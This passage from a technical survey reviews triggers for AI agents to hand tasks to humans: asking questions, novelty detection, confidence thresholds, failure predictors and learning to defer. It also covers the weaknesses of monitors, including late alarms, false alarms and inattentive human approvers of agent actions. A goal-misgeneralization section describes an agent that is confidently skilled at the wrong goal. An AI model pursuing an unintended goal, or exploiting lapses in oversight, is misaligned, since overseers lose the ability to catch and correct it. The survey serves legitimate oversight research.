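An operator can strengthen that rule by changing the agent's instructions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) tested commercial coding agents on the same kind of tasks. OpenAI's Codex solved 7 percent with its standard settings and 53 percent with detailed guidance on when to ask, which included a warning that it would fail if it didn't ask. Its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Similar guidance raised Claude Code only from 3 to 15 percent. Claude Code responded more when the researchers removed a clause that let it skip a question if it thought the existing code contained the answer. The same instructions may therefore produce very different thresholds for asking in different agents.

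Training can also teach agents to ask. In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks with reinforcement learning. Each question that targeted a gap added 0.3 to the reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. At the end, the model received a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had asked about. They report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and the model also solved more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

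This reward contains a threshold like the one in the cost rule. In a task with four gaps, each newly found gap adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 to the reward, so a question raises the expected reward if its chance of targeting a new gap is above about 15 percent. Unlike the Brier score, the reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so the model learns when to ask without necessarily learning how likely it is to succeed.

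Every task in the benchmark has gaps, however, so an agent could do better just by learning to expect that something is missing. The benchmark counts irrelevant questions, but it has no complete tasks that require no questions, so it can't measure how often a trained agent would interrupt people needlessly in ordinary work.

Newer models have closed much of the gap. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed a success rate of 80 percent for the leading model, Muse Wonder 1.0, and 77 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The older Claude Opus 4.6 has risen from 24 percent to 38, so changes in how the test is run may explain some of the newer models' improvement. But the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex have hardly changed, and the leading models are far ahead of all three.

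#### Asking about what matters

A missing fact is worth asking about only if it would change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether models ask about such facts in 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. Zhou calculated which missing facts would change the best plan and added similarly worded facts that wouldn't. Four leading models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of those that didn't, so their questions were only slightly better targeted than indiscriminate ones.

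Real people are also less helpful than simulated ones. Zhou recorded 79 sessions with 19 participants. When an agent proposed an incorrect plan, 43 percent of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 percent of replies from a standard simulated user. The simulated human in HiL-Bench supplies the exact missing information whenever it classifies a question as targeting a gap. With real people, an agent may have to recognise that a reply hasn't resolved its uncertainty, and ask again.

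## Comparing and combining the triggers

Most studies of a handoff trigger compare it only with triggers of the same kind. A few experiments have compared novelty detectors, confidence scores and failure predictors with one another, and others have combined two signals.

### Image classifiers under several kinds of change

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) introduced FD-Shifts, the first large comparison of the families. It compared confidence scores, novelty scores and trained failure predictors by AURC, the error rate among kept cases averaged over all levels of coverage. Some test images came from the same source as the training data. Others had one of 15 kinds of corruption, showed an unfamiliar subgroup of a known class (such as a new breed of ape for a network that distinguishes apes from bears), or belonged to a class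 the network had never learned.

No published method beat softmax confidence across this whole range. If we count a version that averages the network's outputs over 50 runs with random parts switched off, confidence was best or close to best everywhere except on new classes. The table compares plain softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance for a vision transformer (a large image network) trained on CIFAR-10. Figures are AURC times 1,000, so lower is better.

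| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| Corrupted | 9.77 | 16.0 |
| New classes, from CIFAR-100 | 192 | 185 |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 208 | 185 |
| House numbers | 404 | 410 |

Only figures in the same row are comparable. The figures in the last three rows are much higher because every answer about a new class is an error. For these rows, Jaeger and colleagues also removed the familiar images that the network had misclassified, so that a novelty detector would not lose points for failing to flag them.

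Even with this concession, the distance did not beat confidence in every test on new classes. It lowered AURC by 11 percent on TinyImageNet but was slightly worse than confidence on house numbers, which look nothing like the training images. For a transformer classifying animals in wildlife-camera photos, with 40 percent of the classes left out of training, AURC was 360 with the distance and 267 with confidence. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a system using the distance would make about 1.6 times as many errors on the images it kept as one using confidence, averaged over all thresholds.

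Failure predictors were just as uneven. ConfidNet, which is trained to estimate the probability of the true class, halved the AURC of a small network on familiar tissue images, from 10.1 to 5.04, but raised AURC from 62.3 to 143 on familiar wildlife photographs. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet ranked errors better than the averaged softmax confidence, but averaging also made the network more accurate, which gave the averaged version the lower AURC, 67.0 against 72.7. An operator who wants fewer silent failures should therefore compare the benefit of improving the trigger with that of improving the agent.

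The contest also tested whether a network's outputs can separate novelty from ambiguity. In theory, disagreement between the 50 runs should be high on new classes, and the average uncertainty within each run should be high on ambiguous images. But when a small network trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on TinyImageNet classes, the disagreement measure did worse at detecting novelty than the within-run measure (212 versus 196, where lower is better). Measures computed from the same outputs may not provide independent signals.

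Rounding could have reversed part of the result. At the usual 32-bit precision, the computer rounded the transformer's top probability to exactly 1 for 82 percent of familiar CIFAR-10 images, so these images could no longer be ranked. This raised the AURC of softmax confidence from 0.95 to 3.48, well above the 1.48 for the distance. Jaeger and colleagues avoided the problem by using 64-bit numbers.

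These results are four years old, but newer results on larger data show much of the same pattern. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* compared softmax confidence with 18 other scores for a transformer trained on ImageNet. None of the 18 beat confidence when the new classes resembled the familiar ones, and only one did when the new classes looked very different. On CIFAR-100, however, several novelty scores beat confidence on very different images.

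### A novice that can call an expert

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for agents that can hand over control in the middle of a task. At every step, a "novice" agent either acts or lets an expert act, and can take control back later. The 19 environments include grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The novice has mastered easier or more familiar tasks of the same kind but has never worked with the expert.

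Each step the expert takes carries a penalty of *α* times the expert's average reward per step. At *α* = 1, a novice that always calls the expert gets a total reward of about zero. Danesh and colleagues tested six values of *α* and scored triggers by the area under the resulting reward curve, so a trigger has to do well at both low and high penalties.

The novice needs a threshold before it meets either the expert or the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues solved this by rehearsing with weaker agents:

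1. They train a weakened copy of the novice, for instance on 10 demonstrations instead of 100.
2. The weakened copy attempts the familiar training tasks, and the real novice, which is good at those tasks, acts as the expert.
3. They try a range of thresholds and keep the one that earns the most reward.
4. The real novice uses this threshold with the real expert on the new tasks.

The rehearsal works if the weakened copy struggles with familiar tasks in roughly the way the novice will struggle with new ones. Methods that used the rehearsal performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. Choosing the threshold under the real test conditions instead improved results only slightly, except in two games. But a developer has to know roughly how badly the novice will do on the new tasks to weaken the copy by the right amount. Danesh and colleagues also left out environments where they couldn't produce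 a suitable copy, and the rehearsal had worked poorly in many of those.

Triggers based on the novice's output scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD, the one-class novelty detector, in 10 of the 19 environments. This is weaker evidence against novelty detection than it appears, because the comparison included no other novelty detector and Deep SVDD ran with its default settings. One passage in the appendix also describes Deep SVDD as calling the expert when the anomaly score is low, which would be backwards, but the main text describes the rule correctly.

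No method performed best in more than three environments, and calling the expert at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Random calling may do well because a confident agent can get stuck where its score never crosses the threshold, while a random call will eventually free it, though the experiments did not test this.

To find out how much better a trigger could be, Danesh and colleagues trained one by reinforcement learning on the test tasks, with the real expert present. A developer couldn't train a trigger this way before deployment. The trained trigger did substantially better than the existing methods in 10 environments. In a task of packing pairs of objects into boxes, even its worst version scored 0.83, against 0.73 for the best ordinary trigger. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a single threshold on a single score is too simple a rule.

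In 15 of the 19 environments, the trained trigger worked better with the raw picture of the environment than with only the novice's internal features or outputs. Training an agent to do a task therefore doesn't necessarily give it usable information about when it needs help.

The experts were also programs. In the mazes and games they were agents trained on the harder tasks, and for the robot arms they followed hand-written rules. They responded immediately, at a fixed penalty per step, and were unaffected by repeated interruptions.

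### Robots in altered scenes

Lee and Har (2026) made a more recent comparison with a vision-language-action robot model in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They recorded 6,000 simulated attempts under 12 shifts, which moved objects, changed the surroundings or altered an object's appearance. Every attempt in a group took place under the same shift, so a detector that only labelled attempts "familiar" or "new" would have an AUROC of 0.5 for failure. A novelty score could do better only if stranger attempts failed more often.

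The paper's own method makes four copies of the model with small random changes to its weights. If the copies and the original plan different movements for the same scene, the training data probably did not determine what to do there. The robot always carries out the original model's plan. The table compares this method with two novelty scores and two measures of how much the model's plans vary when it generates several.

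| Score | AUROC, average over 12 simulated shifts | AUROC, one task on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from clusters of familiar features | 0.625 | 0.822 |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.948 |
| Entropy of planned positions | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Variance of planned movements | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| Disagreement between altered copies | 0.866 | 0.862 |

In simulation, all three scores based on the robot's actions beat both novelty scores. In the real test, where the robot had to put a black cup in a box after practising only with a green one, random network distillation, a novelty score, was clearly the best. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure are more closely correlated when a robot has just one task in a fixed setting.

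Each simulated shift covered ten tasks, so part of a high AUROC there could also come from recognising which tasks are hard, as with the pooled figures for software agents. That can't explain the real-robot result, which came from a single task. But the real test had only 20 failures and 30 successes. Both tests also used the highest score from the whole attempt, which may have occurred after the robot had already gone wrong.

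#### Alarms that come too late

A novelty detector that scores very well in tests can still fail because of its timing. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target. It succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary attempts. They then made the box larger or heavier, replaced it with a ball, placed it near the edge of the table, or set it moving. The arm still succeeded in 89 of 100 attempts with the box near the edge and 82 of 100 with the heavy box, so many of the altered attempts were unfamiliar but successful.

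Three novelty detectors separated altered from ordinary attempts well, with average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90. One measured the distance to familiar states, and the other two predicted what should happen next and measured the error. Haider and colleagues then asked whether the alarms would prevent accidents, which they defined as dropping the box from more than 10 centimetres. For each accident, they replayed the attempt and stopped the arm earlier and earlier until the box no longer fell. An alarm counted as a success only if it came before the last moment when stopping the arm would have prevented the accident.

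By this standard, the detectors caught on average only 52 to 65 percent of the accidents, and they raised false alarms in 81 to 85 percent of the cases that needed no alarm. In the most extreme case, the moving box, the best detector recognised the disturbance with an AUROC of 0.98, but no detector warned in time of more than 32 percent of the accidents, and all three raised an alarm every time none was needed. In 41 of the 68 accidents with the moving box, stopping the arm would not have helped at any point. A person who could do more than stop the arm might have prevented some of these.

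### A confident agent with the wrong goal

Some failures are hard for both novelty detection and competence estimation to catch. In the CoinRun game, the agent that ran past the moved coin was skilled at what it was doing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. An agent that has learned to run to the end can be correctly confident that it will get there, but that confidence doesn't measure whether it will reach the coin, which is the intended goal.

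In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested several triggers for an agent to ask a supervisor for help. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but the triggers based on the agent's internal state prompted it to ask only after it had made a mistake.

Further tests suggested that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin. During training, running to the end had always collected the coin, so the agent could succeed without tracking it. If so, a novelty detector that uses the agent's features can't detect when the coin moves, just as the network trained on cats and vehicles had few features that distinguished dogs from cats. A detector that used the raw picture would receive the coin's position, but CoinRun generates a new layout for every level, so one object in an unusual place might not stand out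 from the ordinary variation.

A failure predictor could learn to spot the problem from recorded levels with a moved coin, but a developer with such levels could also train the agent on them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. YRC-Bench also includes CoinRun, but it makes the levels harder instead of moving the coin, so its results don't show whether newer triggers handle a wrong goal any better.

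### Two scores with two thresholds

If no single score works everywhere, a developer can use two. The method in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, called double scoring, has three steps:

1. Compute a novelty score for the input. If it fails the novelty threshold, hand over.
2. Otherwise, compute the network's confidence in its answer. If it fails the confidence threshold, hand over.
3. Keep the case only if it passes both.

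The 1,000-input example from the start shows when combining the triggers helps. The overconfident estimate caught 15 failures with 100 handoffs, all on familiar inputs, at a cost of 3,700. The novelty trigger caught 20 other failures with 100 handoffs, at a cost of 3,200. Handing over whenever either trigger fires catches all 35 failures with 200 handoffs, at a cost of 2,200, which is lower than with either alone.

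With a better competence estimate, adding a second trigger can raise the total cost. The more accurate estimate in the example made 100 handoffs, caught 35 failures and had a total cost of 1,700. Suppose 40 of those handoffs were unfamiliar inputs and included 18 of the 20 unfamiliar failures. Adding the novelty trigger would then add 60 handoffs at a cost of 300 and catch two more failures, saving 200, so the total would rise to 1,800. By the cost rule, a second trigger lowers the total cost only if the share of failures among the *extra* handoffs is above the threshold, here 5 percent, regardless of the trigger's success rate on all inputs.

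The table shows the results of double scoring on image collections that mixed familiar classes with new ones. The figures are again AURC times 1,000. "Similar" and "different" describe how much the new classes resembled the familiar ones.

| Scores used | CIFAR-100, similar | CIFAR-100, different | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence alone | 203 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
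| Confidence and energy | 198 | 342 | 241 | 98 |
| Confidence and Mahalanobis distance | 202 | 355 | 226 | 77 |
| Confidence and nearest-neighbour distance | 197 | 335 | 229 | 79 |

The gains were larger on very different images. On ImageNet, adding the Mahalanobis distance to confidence cut AURC by 21 percent for different classes and by 6 percent for similar ones. Used alone, the distance was slightly worse than confidence in both cases, with AURCs of 99 and 252. A weak score can therefore still improve on confidence when combined with it, if it detects errors that confidence misses. Energy, which comes from the same outputs as confidence, added almost nothing on ImageNet.

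Part of the improvement follows from the way the researchers measured it. For each level of coverage, they used the correct answers for the test images to choose the best pair of thresholds, whereas a deployed system has to fix its thresholds in advance. One of the available pairs always switches the novelty score off, so two scores can't do worse than confidence alone in this comparison.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* also includes a test of this kind. The researchers chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 network using CIFAR-10 pictures as the new classes, then applied those thresholds with handwritten digits as the new images. They measured F1, which here combines the share of kept cases that the system answered correctly with the share of all familiar cases that it kept and answered correctly.

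| Thresholds | Confidence only | Novelty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen in advance on other new images | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Chosen with the test answers | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

Using both scores still beat the better single score after the move, but only by 1.1 points. Knowing the right thresholds for the digits would have added another 5.9 points. Setting a threshold for unknown novelty therefore remains difficult, and with two scores the developer has to set two.

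All the unfamiliar images in these experiments belonged to classes the network couldn't name, so handing them over was always right. Ordinary work would probably also include unfamiliar inputs that the network handles correctly, so adding a novelty score would help less.

### Either signal or both

ThriftyDAgger, a 2021 method for teaching robots with human help, also hands over when either of two signals is high. The novelty signal measures how much several separately trained copies of the robot's control model disagree about the next action. The risk signal uses a learned estimate of the robot's chance of completing the task from its current state. The novelty signal is meant for situations that the person's demonstrations didn't cover, and the risk signal for familiar situations where a small mistake ruins the task. The operator decides how often the robot may interrupt, and the method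 sets the thresholds to match.

FIPER, the robot monitor from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, requires both signals at once. It works as follows:

1. Random network distillation scores how unfamiliar the camera images are, using the features the robot's control model computes from them.
2. The control model generates a batch of possible next movements, and FIPER measures their entropy, or how widely they scatter.
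3. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps, so that one odd image doesn't cause an alarm.
4. It raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

Entropy works better than variance for the second step because a robot often has several good options. If it can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, its planned movements form two tight groups. Their variance is high because the groups are far apart, but their entropy is low because each plan clearly belongs to one group. A robot that doesn't know what to do produces widely scattered plans, which have high entropy.

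FIPER needs no recorded failures. Its developers set the thresholds from 50 successful attempts in each simulated task and 10 in each real one. For two of the three ways of setting thresholds they tested, conformal prediction limits the chance of a false alarm during a new successful attempt under familiar conditions. This guarantee does not cover unfamiliar conditions or how many failures FIPER catches.

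The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone.

| Task | Unfamiliar images only | Uncertain movements only | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope (real) | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
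| Pushing a chair (real) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Almost all the gain from combining the signals came from the two real tasks, mostly from the chair task. In simulation, uncertainty about movements alone did as well as the combination. For every method, the researchers chose the window length and threshold type that worked best across these same five tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

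Requiring both signals worked better than accepting either one. With its best thresholds, FIPER, which requires both, caught 92 percent of failures and interrupted 35 percent of successes. The best version in which either signal was enough caught 93 percent of failures but interrupted 57 percent of successes. With more sensitive thresholds, that version caught nearly every failure but interrupted 95 percent of successes.

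Whether an operator should accept that many interruptions depends on the penalties for mistakes and handoffs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts would fail, each mistake has a penalty of 100, each handoff has a penalty of 5, and the human never makes mistakes. If the detection rates stay the same, the resulting penalties are as follows.

| Rule | Handoffs | Silent failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
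| Both signals required | 407 | 8 | 2,835 |
| Either signal | 606 | 7 | 3,730 |
| Either signal, sensitive thresholds | 955 | 0 | 4,775 |
| Hand over everything | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

The sensitive version is better than requiring both signals only when a mistake is at least about 69 times as bad as a handoff. But it hands over 955 of 1,000 attempts, so the operator could hand over everything with about 5 percent more handoffs.

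### Novelty as a reason to distrust an estimate

A novelty detector may be worth keeping even where a competence estimate predicts failure better. Developers train or calibrate every competence estimate on past cases, so they know its accuracy only for similar cases. An input that misleads the agent because it is unfamiliar may make the estimate wrong for the same reason. The estimated chance of success might then be 95 percent with no real basis. A novelty detector could flag such an input without judging the answer. The cost rule would still use the estimate of *p*, and the detector would help indicate whether to trust it.

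If this is right, competence estimates should lose their advantage over novelty scores as inputs move further from the training data. FD-Shifts supports this only for some new classes. On corrupted images and unfamiliar subgroups, softmax confidence still did better than novelty scores, although nobody had calibrated it on such images. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-100, softmax confidence had an AURC of 70 on unfamiliar subgroups, against 158 for the Mahalanobis distance. ConfidNet, a trained estimate, also did well on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with an AURC of 88.8 against 93.0 for plain confidence. It did poorly on wildlife photographs, but its results were almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar images (143 and 144), so a novelty detector could not have warned of the problem.

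Those figures measure only how well a score ranks cases under one kind of change at a time. The argument for using novelty is stronger for calibration, when familiar and unfamiliar cases arrive together. In Kamath and colleagues' question-answering experiments, a confidence of 0.6 meant about 80 percent accuracy on familiar questions and 45 percent on unfamiliar ones. If the cost rule allows a 30 percent chance of failure, the agent should answer the familiar question and hand over the unfamiliar one at the same confidence. Novelty is valuable here even if it doesn't predict which unfamiliar questions the agent will get wrong.

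The experiments with double scoring mixed familiar and unfamiliar images. They support the argument when the two kinds differ greatly, but offer less support when new inputs resemble familiar ones, which is also when a person might not notice that the agent can't handle them. FIPER's results count against the simplest version of the argument, that unfamiliarity is enough reason to distrust a confident robot. If that were true, an alarm on either signal should have worked best, but FIPER did better by not raising an alarm in unfamiliar scenes when the robot's planned movements were consistent.

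A novelty detector can check a competence estimate only if it has information that the estimate lacks. In CoinRun, for example, both will fail if they depend on features that leave out the coin. A separately trained detector is more independent of the estimate, but it reacts to more differences that don't matter.

When developers have records of failures, the evidence favours using novelty as one of several inputs to the failure predictor, because the predictor can then learn how much weight to give it. Kamath and colleagues' best predictor used passage length this way. Adding a feature distance with a poorly chosen weight can make results worse, as it did in ShiftGuard. Without failure records, or when the first mistake would be irreversible, a separate novelty gate is easier to justify, but the operator has to accept more needless handoffs.

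### What each trigger needs, catches and misses

| Trigger | Needs | Catches | Misses | Typical needless handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector | Familiar inputs, but no failures | Inputs clearly unlike the training data, even before the first failure | Familiar failures, and new inputs whose features look familiar | An altered input the agent can handle |
| Confidence threshold | The agent's scores, and labelled cases to set the threshold | Errors the agent is unsure about, including many on altered inputs | Confident errors, especially ones that every sample repeats | A correct answer with low confidence |
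| Failure predictor | Recorded successes and failures of the current agent | Failures like the recorded ones, including some confident errors | New kinds of failure, and many early failures within a run | A success on a task that usually fails |
| Competence model | Feedback from people or past results, or training that rewards accurate estimates | Tasks beyond the agent's ability, in time to plan around them | Tasks on which the agent overestimates itself, and gaps that appear only during the work | A task that a supervisor wrongly refused in the past |
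| Count of repeated failures | A reliable sign that each attempt has failed | An agent that is stuck | Failures the agent reports as successes, and a first mistake that is irreversible | An agent about to succeed on its next attempt |
| Novelty or low confidence | Two scores and two thresholds | Whatever either signal catches | Confident errors on inputs that look familiar | All those of both signals |
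| Novelty and low confidence | Two scores and two thresholds | Failures in unfamiliar situations where the agent is also unsure | Familiar failures, and confident errors on new inputs | An unfamiliar success that began uncertainly |

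## What a handoff achieves after the trigger fires

A trigger determines when to interrupt an agent, but the result also depends on what happens after the interruption. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran three agents on the same tasks with and without a monitor that could interrupt them. They found that a monitor can predict failure well and still make an agent perform much worse.

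### Recovery and disruption

An interruption can rescue a run that would have failed, which is a recovery, or ruin one that would have succeeded, which is a disruption. Let *p* be the agent's failure rate without interruptions. Let *r* be the share of those failures that turn into successes when the monitor is on, and *d* the share of successes that turn into failures. The monitor then changes the success rate by

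*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

which is positive when

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*)

If recoveries and disruptions are equally likely, interrupting helps only an agent that fails more than half the time.

In one test, the language model Qwen-3-8B did chores in a simulated household. In a pilot with 50 tasks, *r* was about 12 percent and *d* about 56 percent, so the threshold was 0.56/0.68, or 82 percent. The agent's failure rate of about 89 percent was above that threshold, so interrupting it should help, even though this would ruin more than half of the successful runs. The formula gives a gain of 4.7 percentage points, which matches the best result in the pilot. On the full set of 202 tasks, the most reliable gain was 2.8 points, from a success rate of 5.8 percent to 8.6 percent.

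The monitor was a small language model trained on records of earlier runs. On tasks that weren't in its training data, it predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60 percent, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions. Both responses were automatic, so neither was a handoff to a human.

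On questions that require combining facts from several articles, the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64 percent to 38 percent with rollbacks and to about 35 percent with warnings. With the same monitor, GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and 4 percentage points.

All the losses came from runs in which the agent would have answered correctly in its first or second step. One question was which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. The agent had the right answer at once, but the monitor interrupted it, and the agent began to search. The search set off another alarm, and the agent used up its steps without giving an answer. For MiniMax-M2.1, the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3 to 46 percent.

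The AUROC of 0.94 may overstate the monitor's ability because it pools 1,372 steps from only 21 tasks, so part of it may reflect which tasks were hard. Qwen-3-8B succeeded on the questions 57 percent of the time without interruptions, 51 percent with the monitor, and 49 percent with random interruptions at the same rate.

But even perfect prediction would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that interrupting only the runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success by 4 to 8 percentage points. For Qwen-3-8B, success would have risen from 57 to 64.7 percent, which means that rollbacks rescued only 18 percent of the failures. Better prediction reduces disruption, but rescuing more of the failures requires better help. A person who could rescue 80 percent of them would have raised success to 91 percent.

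Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring *r* and *d* in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching a monitor on. That gives only rough estimates, since an agent that succeeds on a tenth of 50 tasks leaves about five successes for estimating *d*. The pilot tasks also need to be the kind the agent will do. Across two question sets combined, GLM-4.7 had a recovery rate of 25 percent and a disruption rate of 15 percent, which put the failure-rate threshold at 38 percent. It failed on 66 percent of the harder set, so the monitor should have helped there, but success fell by 3 to 11 points. That set had only 30 tasks, so the fall could be due to chance.

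### Adding the cost of a human

A handoff to a human also takes up the human's time. If a success is worth *V* and a handoff costs *c*, handing over changes the expected value by *V*[*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*] − *c*. It is worthwhile when

*p* > (*d* + *c*/*V*)/(*r* + *d*)

In the household example, a cost of only 5 percent of *V* would raise the threshold from 82 to 90 percent, just above the agent's failure rate.

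Suppose instead that a human takes over the whole case and gets it wrong with probability *q*, whether or not the agent would have failed. The human then corrects a share 1 − *q* of the agent's failures and gets wrong a share *q* of the cases the agent would have gotten right, so *r* = 1 − *q* and *d* = *q*. The denominator becomes 1, and the condition becomes *p* > *q* + *c*/*V*. This is the basic cost rule, with *c* as the cost of a handoff and *V* as the cost of a mistake.

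The simple rule is too optimistic if *q* comes from people who worked on fresh cases, because someone who takes over mid-run may inherit deleted files or a misleading record of what the agent has done. The table compares the household result with two invented handoffs.

| Intervention | *r* | *d* | Threshold, no cost | Threshold, cost of 5% of *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic correction in the household | 12% | 56% | 82% | 90% |
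| Human starts afresh and errs 10% of the time | 90% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Human inherits half-finished work | 40% | 10% | 20% | 30% |

If the agent has a 25 percent chance of failure and handing over carries a 5 percent penalty, it should hand over a fresh case but continue with a half-finished one. The score threshold for handing over should therefore change as the task progresses.

### Comparing the agent with the human on each case

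The human's error rate also varies from case to case. Learning to defer accounts for this by comparing the agent's accuracy with the human's on the same input. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the term and replaced the fixed penalty in Chow's rule with the loss from the human's decision.

They give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising these, the model should classify them itself despite its low confidence.

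Madras and colleagues tested the idea by predicting whether defendants would reoffend, with a second model standing in for the human. The stand-in had one extra piece of information about each defendant, but the researchers reversed 30 percent of its predictions for younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the model that could defer to it. The deferring model learned to hand over more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. The best combinations were more accurate than either model alone, so a weaker decision-maker can still be worth consulting on the right cases.

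Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a single network to hand over whenever the human is at least as likely as the model to be right, which is the best rule when all mistakes are equally bad and handoffs are free. The network has one output for each class and an additional output for handing over. For a training case with the correct answer *y*, the loss is

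−log *s*(*y*) − [human was right] · log *s*(defer)

where *s* is the softmax probability of an output, and the bracket is 1 if the human was right and 0 otherwise. The human's correct answers therefore push up the output for handing over.

With perfect training, each output is proportional to the corresponding chance of being right. If the model's best answer has a 70 percent chance of being right and the human has a 90 percent chance, the outputs are 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 for that answer and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for handing over. The second output is larger, so the case goes to the human.

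Mozannar and Sontag tested this on CIFAR-10 with real human labels. For each picture, they drew the simulated person's answer at random from about fifty people's labels, so the simulated person was right 95 percent of the time. They compared their method with one that estimates the model's confidence and the human's reliability separately.

| Method | Accuracy of model and human together | Share kept by the model | Accuracy on kept images |
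|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |
| Trained together | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |

Training the two decisions together prevented 1.2 more mistakes per 100 images but required about 28 more handoffs. That is worthwhile only if a mistake is at least 23 times as bad as a handoff. The method allows a penalty for handoffs, but the training in this test did not include one.

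High overall accuracy can also hide unequal treatment. In another of their tests, a model and a simulated human checked tweets for offensive language. The model alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other harmless tweets. The gap was 3 points for the human alone, but 45 points when the method with separate estimates divided the work between them.

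Novelty and low competence aren't enough to determine who should decide. A novelty score doesn't measure what the human knows. A road sign that is new to a car may be routine for a person, while a new disease may be unfamiliar to both the model and the doctor. A competence estimate gives the agent's chance of failure, *p*, but not the human's, *q*. Even an agent with a 5 percent chance of failure should hand over if the human fails once in 1,000 cases and a mistake is 100 times as bad as a handoff.

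Learning to defer requires records of what people decided on the same kind of case, and these are expensive to collect. Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for only 5,000 of their training images and had to predict human errors on the other 50,000. On unfamiliar inputs, the estimates of both the agent's accuracy and the human's may be wrong. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes extensions to several experts and to numerical predictions, which offer more options for handing over a case but require estimating more error rates.

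### The load on people

An accurate monitor can still produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 steps, of which 2 percent are failures, and it detects 90 percent of the failures and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the other steps. It would raise 180 correct alarms and 490 false ones.

| | Steps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 200 | 180 |
| Sound steps | 9,800 | 490 |
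| Total | 10,000 | 670 |

Only 27 percent of the 670 alarms are real. Checking all 670 would take a person 22 hours at two minutes each. If a better agent failed on only 0.5 percent of steps and the monitor stayed the same, there would still be about 540 alarms, and only 8 percent of them would be real.

A monitor can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. If a mistake carries a penalty of 100, a handoff carries a penalty of 5, and the human never errs, then handing over on all 670 alarms adds 3,350 and the 20 missed failures add 2,000. The total penalty of 5,350 is far below the 20,000 for leaving all 200 failures alone. This calculation assumes that the person stays equally careful through all 670 alarms.

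Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how carefully people check a coding agent's requests for permission to act. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to work with its agent. Partway through each session, one request contained a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it only 13.6 percent of the time. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

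If people caught only 13.6 percent of the 180 real failures among the 670 alarms, they would stop 24. The total cost would be about 20,900, slightly more than without any monitor. The condition with *r* and *d* leads to the same conclusion. With *r* at 13.6 percent, no disruption and a handoff cost of 5 percent of *V*, handing over is worthwhile only if at least 37 percent of alarms are real, and here about 27 percent are.

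The problem is probably smaller for a selective trigger than the experiment suggests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed. They also had to approve ordinary actions, so nearly every request they saw was harmless. People might pay more attention if a quarter of the requests were real problems. In ordinary use, people reject 3 percent of Claude Code's permission requests but 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. They may look more closely when a request involves a real choice, although they will reject some plans over taste rather than errors.

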